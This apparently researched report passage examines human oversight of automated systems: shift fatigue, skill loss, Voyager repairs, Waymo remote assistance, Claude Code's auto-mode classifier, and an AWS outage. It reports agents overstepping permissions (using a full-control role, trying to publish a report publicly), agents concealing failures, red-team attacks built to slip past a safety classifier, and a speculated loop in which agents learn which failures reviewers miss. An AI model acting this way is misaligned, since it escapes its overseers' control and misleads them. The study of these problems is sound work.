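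The US Navy used a schedule of five hours on and ten hours off, which moved each sailor's watch and bedtime to a different part of the day every time. Nita Shattuck and Panagiotis Matsangas of the Naval Postgraduate School compared it with three hours on and nine off at the same times each day. Sailors on the fixed schedule did better on a reaction test. But that schedule needs four teams and reduces the time on watch from an average of eight hours a day to six. Sailors may have done better because of the regular hours, the shorter watches, or the additional time to sleep.

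Crews of remotely piloted aircraft go home after each shift, which should make rest easier, but their shifts have to cover day and night because the aircraft may stay in the air longer than any crew can work. Anthony Tvaryanas and Glen MacPherson surveyed US Air Force crews before and after their unit adjusted its shift system, and found no significant reduction in fatigue. Such a survey cannot show how many events the crews missed, but it suggests that changing the order of shifts may achieve little if crews still have too few people or too little sleep.

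### Rules on rest and working hours

Air traffic controllers in the United States have often worked two evening shifts, two early shifts and a midnight shift within about four days. This backward rotation gives them a long weekend, but it shortens the rest before each earlier start. In a NASA study, controllers slept an average of 5.8 hours a day during the working week and only about three hours before a midnight shift.

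In April 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration, which employs most of these controllers, announced that they would get at least 10 hours off between shifts, up from nine in most cases, and at least 12 hours before a midnight shift. A July agreement with the controllers' union also required 12 hours off after a midnight shift and limited consecutive overtime, starting with the 2025 schedules. A controller who finishes at 2 p.m. can no longer come back at 10 p.m. the same day.

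Most evidence on the effects of extra rest comes from hospitals. In the Danish records, the risk of injury was 32% higher after 9 to 11 hours between shifts than after 15 to 17 hours, and 24% higher after 12 to 14 hours. These ranges are too wide to show the effect of one more hour, and 10 hours is still less than the 11 that Garde and colleagues recommend.

Researchers disagree on whether short rests between shifts also endanger the people workers are supposed to protect. *A longitudinal study on the association between quick returns and occupational accidents* (Vedaa, Harris and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,692 Norwegian nurses for two years. Nurses who went from fewer than 35 rests of under 11 hours a year to more than 35 reported over eight times as many incidents that harmed patients as nurses who stayed below 35, though the data were compatible with anything from about three to 26 times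 as many. Nurses who went from above 35 to below 35 reported about a quarter as many as those who stayed above.

*Associations between shift work characteristics and work-related accidents and dozing off* (2026) combined a survey with employers' records of working time. Healthcare workers with the average number of short rests, about 26 a year, injured themselves 74% more often than those with none, an increase of about 2% for each short rest, but did not report more harm to patients. Records measure working hours more accurately than memory does, so the newer result weakens the case that short rests endanger patients. However, the study still relies on workers to notice and report harm, which they may fail to do when tired.

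Nuclear plants have stricter limits on hours, and the case of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania shows why regulators cared. On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, particularly on the night shift, for at least five months. It concluded that supervisors and managers either knew and tolerated this or should have known. No accident had happened, but operators in a smoothly running plant can sleep through many shifts before anything goes wrong, so a good safety record did not prove that they were alert.

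The Commission had recommended limits on working hours in 1982, but these operators still fell asleep. Binding limits took effect in October 2009. Operators may work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and must normally have ten hours off between shifts. Buncefield's supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days, which would have exceeded the weekly limit.

The effect of these rules is hard to measure because every plant had to comply at about the same time, which left no comparison group, and because serious errors are rare. The rules also allow 12-hour shifts, even though Fischer and colleagues estimate that the risk of injury is 77% higher on a 12-hour shift than on an eight-hour one. Plants with 12-hour shifts have two handovers a day instead of three, so a stricter limit would reduce some fatigue but lose more context at handovers. A limit on hours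 also would not have dealt with managers who tolerated sleeping.

### Manual skill, diagnosis and lost knowledge

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested Bainbridge's prediction that manual skill fades without use by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were a little rusty but mostly intact, even though the pilots seldom practised them.

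The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. They lost track of where the aircraft was without a map display, were unsure what to do next to stay on the route, and failed to recognise instrument faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that keeping these abilities depends on how actively pilots follow the flight while the automation is in control. If so, an hour of hand flying will not be enough for a supervisor who has stopped working out what the system should be doing. But the researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much each had lost.

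Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a change over time, in a study of doctors who used AI to find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With 1,443 examinations, the margin of error on the six-point fall is about 4.5 points.

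The result is worrying because it concerns experienced doctors doing their real job. But the two periods involved different patients, and the later ones may have had fewer growths. The doctors may also have searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI pointing things out, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would continue.

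The design of the AI tool also matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey mathematics practice sessions with or without a language model. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did better in practice than those without a model, but scored 17% worse in a later exam where no one had one. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did much better in practice and no worse in the exam. These students were learning a skill for the first time, and experts trying to keep one may respond differently.

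An organisation can also lose knowledge when the people who have it leave, even if nobody's skill has faded. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had struggled to make a material called Fogbank, which it had produced in the 1980s. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory later found that the material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original makers had not known the impurity was important, so better records would have helped but could not have included that detail.

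Knowledge of a supervised system can be lost in the same way. An operator who has freed a sticking gauge a dozen times knows something that may not be in the maintenance log. While the automation works, nobody needs that knowledge, so its loss may go unnoticed until a fault occurs.

### Whether supervising AI agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when people supervise software agents, "oversight degrades the overseer" through both fatigue and skill loss. Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them and repeatedly asks for approval, so people begin to approve without looking closely. They also do less of the work themselves and lose the knowledge they would need to judge it.

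AI agents may add a feedback loop, because developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat approval as a sign of success, training may produce agents whose work is easier to approve but harder to check. An agent might also learn which failures its reviewers tend to miss.

This position paper contains no experiment of its own. Its best-supported claim, which laboratory experiments have shown repeatedly, is that people monitor reliable automation poorly and find it hard to take over. Developers' accounts of approval fatigue suggest that this also happens with agents, but they do not show how common it is.

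There is less evidence for the claim about lasting damage. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used a language model. That may mean only that they were doing less of the work at the time, and it does not show that they would be worse at catching an agent's mistakes a month later. Much of this evidence also concerns people who let AI do a task for them, while a supervisor who actively looks for errors may be practising a skill. In the experiment with 36 programmers, participants resolved more silent defects in the second round than in the first, although they had received feedback that supervisors at work may never get.

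The feedback loop is an inference from separate findings: people prefer agreeable models, models can learn to seek approval, and agents sometimes conceal failures. Each part is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not claim to have observed all of it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. These are reasons why adapting may be harder, but only a study that follows supervisors over time could show whether they fail to adapt.

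Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that these tools can help, but a tired reader may not use an explanation, or may trust the agent more because it offers one. A further objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules still require human oversight.

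Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation, either between different tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Moving a reviewer to another queue of agent output may relieve boredom but does nothing to preserve programming skill. A day of programming without AI may preserve that skill, but it will not restore lost sleep. They also suggest planting known errors and giving a reviewer who misses one a break, a rotation or retraining. However, a single miss is weak evidence of fatigue or lost skill, since a reviewer who reliably catches 80% of errors still misses one in five.

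Unassisted practice also takes time from supervision. If each of ten reviewers spends one day in ten working without AI, the organisation needs an eleventh reviewer or has to give each of the ten about 11% more to check on the remaining days. The airport records suggest that people miss more when their workload is heavier, so a rotation meant to protect skill could reduce detection unless the organisation hires enough staff to cover it.

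## Operating records: where people still supervise, and why

Companies and agencies that run automated systems keep records of when those systems need human help. These records cover far more real work than any experiment, but the operators usually decide what to count and publish, and outsiders can seldom check the figures.

### Spacecraft that wait for instructions

Commands take hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so engineers on Earth cannot stop a fault as it develops. The spacecraft therefore carries fault protection, a set of programs and circuits that check for known symptoms, such as a low voltage or an unresponsive computer, and start a stored response to each. These responses may repeat an operation, restart a computer or switch to a spare. If none of this works, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its scientific work, turns off equipment it can do without, points itself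 so that it has power and can receive commands, and waits. If no command arrives for a set period, a timer makes the spacecraft try its spare receiver, in case its radio is broken.

Waiting for human help is sometimes unsafe. New Horizons, a NASA probe, went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto, because its main computer was overloaded. Engineers had it working normally again within days. For the flyby, they changed its rules so that it would restart and continue with its plan after a fault, because waiting for instructions would have made it miss its chance to observe Pluto.

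Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, shows what people can add when they have time. On 14 November 2023 it began to send a repeating pattern of ones and zeros instead of data, although it still received and carried out commands. Engineers traced the problem to the computer that packages measurements for transmission, but restarting it did not help. On 1 March 2024 they sent a command that made the computer try other parts of its software, and the reply contained a copy of its memory. They compared this with an earlier copy, found that about 3% of the memory was corrupted, and traced the damage to a single chip.

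Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers decided to move the code it had held. Because no free space was large enough for all of it, they split the code into pieces, stored these in different places and corrected the references between them. On 18 April they sent the part that handles data on the spacecraft's own condition. A signal took about 22.5 hours each way, so they did not learn until 20 April that the repair had worked. By June all four working instruments were sending usable data.

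Voyager's fault protection had no stored response to this fault. The engineers had an old copy of the memory, an understanding of the 46-year-old code, and a command route that bypassed the broken computer. They could take five months because the fault caused the spacecraft to lose data but did not endanger it.

Fault protection can also create work for the people it is meant to help. In October 2024, engineers commanded Voyager 1 to turn on a heater. The spacecraft's fault protection apparently responded to the extra demand for power by slowing transmissions and then switching to a weaker transmitter last used in 1981. The engineers had to search for the signal before they could find out what had happened.

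### Remote staff for driverless cars

A driverless car can often stop safely, so its makers can use a similar arrangement over much shorter distances. In remote assistance, the car's software sends a question to a person in an operations centre, such as how to get round an obstacle. The person answers or suggests a path, and the software decides whether to follow the advice. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance.

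Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. The staff wait in a pool instead of watching particular cars. Each answers a question, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. In the terms used earlier, they are on call, so their main difficulty is judging an unfamiliar scene quickly.

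The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so the average ride would get less than two minutes of human attention even if staff were never idle. Waymo still has about 14 times as many staff per car as Goodall's calculation implied, which was one operator for roughly every 600 cars on the road. The comparison is rough because Waymo's staff also check whether cars are clean, respond to collisions and arrange towing, and because some of the 3,000 cars are parked.

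How often the cars ask for help, and how often the answer changes what they do, would show how much they depend on people. Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies for this information in February 2026. All seven refused, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In its reply, which his office published with the other companies' letters, Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a count of requests would mislead because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before anyone answers. That is a good reason to publish both figures, but no reason to withhold them. Without them, nobody outside the company can calculate a fan-out.

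The letters show that the work changes as the software improves. Motional, another of the seven companies, wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. People are increasingly left with the work that engineers have not yet automated, as Bainbridge predicted.

The companies manage fatigue in different ways. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's remote staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. Waymo lets people log out whenever they feel tired, but the sleep experiments described earlier suggest that people often don't notice their fatigue. None of the letters compares error rates under different schedules.

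A person's answer can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) reports preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

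The car responded correctly at first, but the human check reversed that response. Markey's office fairly cites the case against the industry's claim that the software ignores unsafe advice. The office also asks whether the worker had a US driving licence, as part of its criticism of Waymo for employing about half of its remote staff in the Philippines. But this worker was in Michigan, so the case provides little evidence about staff overseas. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

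### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes also sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was new.

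Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. At around 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose 70 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 140 a minute. If 130 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long, but if 150 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. These numbers are invented, but the power cut was a real, smaller version of the citywide stoppage Goodall had imagined.

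Waymo and the city describe the damage differently. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so the city seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The remaining stops fit the city's figure of 63 cars that people had to collect, but Waymo's filing mentions only two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car. The city also reports problems that a company's log of its own cars would not necessarily show: Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

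Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The record supports his view. The cars could usually cross the intersections, but Waymo ran out of capacity to confirm that they should. Waymo had evidence of a spreading power cut for five hours, but apparently nobody had the job of asking what would happen if every car in the area requested confirmation.

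Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Its director of product management told a city hearing that cars in such a region need not contact remote staff about dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company's remedy was thus partly to remove a human check, which should prevent the same queue. But Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's view that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Besides cutting the power, an earthquake could block roads and damage the phone network, and a rule about dark signals would not help with either.

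### How people supervise coding agents

Users of coding agents can choose how closely to supervise them. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before each action that might do harm. Users could also let it act without asking and interrupt when they saw a problem.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how this choice changes with experience. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported. According to notes on the site jc-aiwiki, the share passed 40% among people with about 750 sessions behind them, while the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

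These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, but someone who has switched to automatic approval has to interrupt it. Experienced users therefore seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as interrupting more when something looks unusual. The figures do not show whether users interrupt at the right moments, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent before their 750th session.

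The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Most people will do something else during a turn that long, though they can easily sit through a typical one.

Anthropic went further in August 2026, when it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automatic classifier would review each action in place of the user for most individual and team subscribers. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking for approval.

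To support the change, Anthropic first notes that users approved 97% of permission requests. This alone is weak evidence, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic has stronger evidence from a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the researchers were measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

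Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to calculate what a person would add to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Together, they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, which is the problem illustrated by the earlier arithmetic.

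The testers had less to lose than most users because they were working in a test environment on projects that were not their own. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either side in this test, and a classifier can block more dangerous commands by blocking more of everything. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but did not report how many of the blocks were justified.

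The testers' hit rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a steep vigilance decrement, but part of the fall may be a selection effect, because the testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who approved quickly all along. Anthropic could separate the two effects by placing the dangerous command at a random point for each tester and comparing people who worked at the same pace.

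Data from real use agree with the test but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so people working on riskier systems may have kept manual approval. If the classifier led to more flags for minor matters, that would also lower its percentage.

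Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did part of the testing by building attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo's attacks were deliberately hard, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

One of Anthropic's results supports human review. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan describes what the agent thinks the user wants, and users know what they want better than any classifier does, whereas a permission request is often a line of code whose consequences are hard to see. People may therefore be much more useful before a task begins than during it, although users may sometimes reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than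 because the agent made an error.

### Reviewing thirty thousand agents

In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. The company did not say how many of their actions needed review, but even low assumptions imply a large number of reviewers. If each agent asks for approval once an hour and each request takes one minute to review, 500 reviewers must be working at all times. Staffing those positions around the clock with people who work 40 hours a week takes about 2,100 employees, before holidays and breaks. If each request takes 10.8 minutes, the average time that programmers in the earlier experiment spent on tasks in which they caught a silent defect, 5,400 reviewers must be working at all times.

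With a team of 70, the size of Waymo's, each reviewer would have about eight seconds an hour for each agent.

People who guard computer networks already get more alerts than they can handle. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 survey by a security company in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. They propose, but have not yet tested, showing operators fewer low-value alerts when they are busy, and estimating how busy they are from what is happening around them. On a submarine, for example, a crowded sea takes up the crew's attention just when a cyberattack would do the most damage. Similarly, the San Francisco power cut both created the requests and made slow answers more harmful.

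An organisation with too few reviewers can have them review only the requests that an automatic check flags. If the check flags one request in 100, five reviewers are enough for 30,000 agents under the assumptions above. But the reviewers will never see the faulty actions that the check allows.

The alternative is to review a random sample. Suppose one request in 10,000 is faulty, which gives three faults an hour. Five reviewers who together check a random 1% of requests will see a fault about once every 33 hours, and about 99% of faults will go through unseen. Sampling can reveal a general problem with the agents, but it stops hardly any individual actions.

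Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which a person looks at behaviour over many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation. As the number of agents grows, systemic oversight becomes more practical than real-time oversight. It would also have suited the power cut, where each remote worker saw one car at one intersection and somebody needed to see the total. But it works too slowly to prevent harm that cannot be undone, so actions that could cause such harm still need to be blocked in advance.

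### Six reasons for keeping a person

Accuracy explains only some of the supervision in these records. Voyager's engineers were there for *rare situations*, faults that nobody had planned for. Designers can automate the response to a rare event once it has happened, as Waymo did, but people remain to handle events that haven't happened yet. How useful they are depends on whether they still have the skill, information and time that Voyager's engineers had.

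*Missing authority* is another reason people still supervise. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full control of the account. It also describes one that could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website. Both actions were technically possible but unauthorised. A more capable agent might make such mistakes less often, but only the owner of the data can decide whether the report may be public. Some tasks also involve other institutions. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a child in California, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

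Companies may also keep human supervisors to limit their own liability. If a user has approved a command that deletes a database, the developer can argue that the user shares the responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly control. Operating records can't show how common this motive is, since a company is unlikely to write it down.

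*Public trust* puts conflicting pressures on companies. San Francisco's officials complained that Waymo's staff answered too slowly and wanted to know when it would have more capacity. Markey's office treats frequent human help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than their makers claim. Hiring more remote staff would address the officials' complaint but might reinforce the office's view. The office has also announced plans for a bill on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need and what companies must report.

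The law sometimes requires human supervision regardless of a system's operating record. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for certain police and border uses.

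These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need were late. The delay leaves time to settle how a company should show that its overseers are effective, since the Article doesn't specify this and sets no minimum hit rate.

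The last reason is *the difficulty of proving that the person is unnecessary*. A safe record does not prove this, because it includes the person's work. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. Those cars had remote staff on call, so the figure can't show what would happen without that staff. To find out, a company would have to withdraw the staff from some cars or some kinds of request and compare the results, as Waymo could now do for dark traffic signals.

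### Flying with fewer pilots

Airliners show how hard that proof can be. On long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, so that some long flights would need only two pilots. A more distant proposal is to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

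The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of both ideas and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate, with present cockpits, that a lone pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. They were concerned about a pilot falling ill or asleep with nobody watching, mistakes a colleague would have caught, a resting pilot who has just woken up, and toilet breaks. The agency turned to cockpit technology that could make two-pilot flying safer.

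There is a reasonable argument for letting one pilot sleep during the cruise, when both pilots now mostly watch automation that seldom fails. Laboratory evidence suggests that people do this badly. A pilot who has slept may be more useful during the landing than one who has spent eight hours watching instruments. Airlines would also save money, which gives them a reason to overrate the benefits.

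Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, but their argument for keeping two pilots in the cockpit also fits the evidence. An aircraft at cruising altitude cannot safely stop when something fails, so somebody must be able to take over at once. A pilot called from a bunk would have just woken up and would not know what had happened. The second pilot is also an independent check on the first, and may be the only such check when a fault develops slowly.

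The study found that the case for the safety of flying with one pilot in the cruise was incomplete, not that the practice is dangerous. In aviation, the party that wants a change has to show that it is safe. Regulators expect any single technical failure condition that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating such a rate from flight hours alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year would need 750 years. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on analysing and testing the parts of a system, which is consistent with Butler and Finelli's argument about software. But nobody has a comparable list of everything a second pilot does, including pointing out errors that are then corrected and never reported.

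### When required oversight does harm

Companies that want to reduce supervision can now cite safety as well as convenience. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier stops 89% of dangerous commands, while users who approve commands themselves stop 14%. In the power cut, asking for confirmation delayed cars that could have crossed safely. At the school bus, the human answer led a car that had correctly stopped to commit an offence. Requiring human input at such points can make a system less safe. This argument is strongest where developers have tested the person and the machine on the same cases and the results can be checked. So far, most of the tests come from companies that benefit from the results, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

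People who want to keep human supervision can accept all of this. A reviewer who misses 86% of dangerous commands in a stream of routine requests may still be the only one who knows that the whole task is a mistake. The user who rejects a plan, the engineer who moves code off a dead chip and the pilot who takes over from an ill colleague are doing different work from someone who clicks "approve". Removing the person who clicks "approve" is no reason to remove the others. But an organisation that cuts its reviewers may also lose the staff who would have known what to do in an emergency.

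In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, such as those used in decisions about bail or benefits. He argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, because they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and may make the decision worse or more biased when they overrule it. He also argues that the policies do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its errors, and by letting the agency and the seller blame that person when it fails.

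Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. Under such a rule, an agency that got a result like Anthropic's 13.6% would find out before adopting the system, and it could not list human approval as a safeguard.

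Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, and warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. They conclude that organisations should design oversight better, with named people, training, time and clear responsibilities. Article 14 similarly requires that people be able to intervene, not merely be present. Whether this answers Green depends on whether anyone checks that the oversight works. A company could follow all of these recommendations and still have reviewers who miss most faults, which only a test with known faults would reveal.

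Such tests are easier when everyone agrees on the right decision. For example, a company can plant a dangerous command, such as one to delete a live database, and count how many people stop it. In a bail hearing, people disagree about the right decision, and nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released, so a hit rate has no agreed meaning. In those cases, Green's earlier question of whether an agency should use the algorithm at all matters more than how well somebody watches it.

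## What incident investigations show about machine repair and human rescue

An investigation can trace one failure through the five steps of correction (detect, locate, choose a repair, apply it, confirm it) and show where the machine stopped and what people did next. Three well-documented cases involve an Amazon cloud service, an airliner and a driverless test car. Amazon wrote the account of its own failure, and government investigators examined the other two.

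### How Amazon's software deleted its own address

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, removed every internet address for its DynamoDB database in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how. DynamoDB is one of AWS's main databases, and many other AWS services depend on it. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and receives the numeric addresses of machines that can take the request. Those machines change all the time, so AWS updates the directory automatically.

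One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan, which lists the machines to use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, write the plans into the directory. The copies run in separate groups of data centres, so that losing one group does not stop the updates. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied. When it finishes, the Enactor deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied.

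On 19 October this went wrong in four stages:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found that it was newer, and began to apply it. Unusual delays then forced it to retry several updates.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was out of date by then, so nothing prevented this.
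4. The second Enactor, now cleaning up, deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. But that plan was now in use, so all the addresses disappeared with it.

Deleting the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply any later plan. A newer plan with working addresses would have been a suitable repair, so the system failed at the fourth step, applying the repair. The three Enactors were a precaution against losing a data centre, and they did not help here because all of them followed the same procedure and encountered the same inconsistent state (a common-cause fault). The redundancy was also part of the cause, because the error needed two Enactors working at once. The Enactors' rules allowed at least one state from which they could not recover, unlike Dijkstra's ring of machines, described earlier, which recovers from any starting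 state.

The addresses vanished at 11:48 p.m., and AWS engineers started work immediately. By 12:38 a.m. they had traced the outage to the directory record. By 1:15 they had put temporary measures in place, which also repaired internal tools that the failure had damaged and that they needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the records by 2:25, after 2 hours and 37 minutes, about a third of which they spent locating the fault.

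### Failures during the recovery

The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, and more than four-fifths of that time came after the engineers had repaired the original fault.

First, customers could not start new virtual machines. AWS manages the physical servers that host them through leases, which a manager program renews by checking each server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48. When DynamoDB recovered, the manager began renewing a huge number of leases at once. This took so long that requests expired before the manager could complete them, and it then added new attempts to the queue. If the wait in a queue is always ten minutes and each request expires after five, the manager works only on requests that have already expired.

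AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so its engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to make things worse. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected manager machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. The manager's automatic repair had been the right one from the start, and the engineers helped mainly by reducing how much of it the manager attempted at once.

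Automatic protection caused the next failure. AWS's load balancers spread incoming traffic over many machines, and a separate system checks the machines' health and takes bad ones out of service. That morning the checking system was bringing in new machines before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines failed one check, left service, then passed the next check and returned. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered automatic failover. Failover moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres, and here it removed capacity that customers needed.

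In this incident, automatic failover responded to false alarms, and the repair itself caused the harm. Monitoring systems detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers did not switch off automatic failover until 9:36, after which the connection errors stopped. They left it off until 2:09 p.m., so for four and a half hours a real failure would not have triggered it. Before turning off a safety mechanism, somebody has to judge that its false alarms have become more dangerous than the faults it guards against, and the monitoring systems could not make that judgement.

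In a smaller failure that night, a silent fault locked legitimate users out of the customer support website for almost three hours. The website had moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass a supporting system that failed to respond. But the supporting system did respond, with invalid data, so the website did not bypass it.

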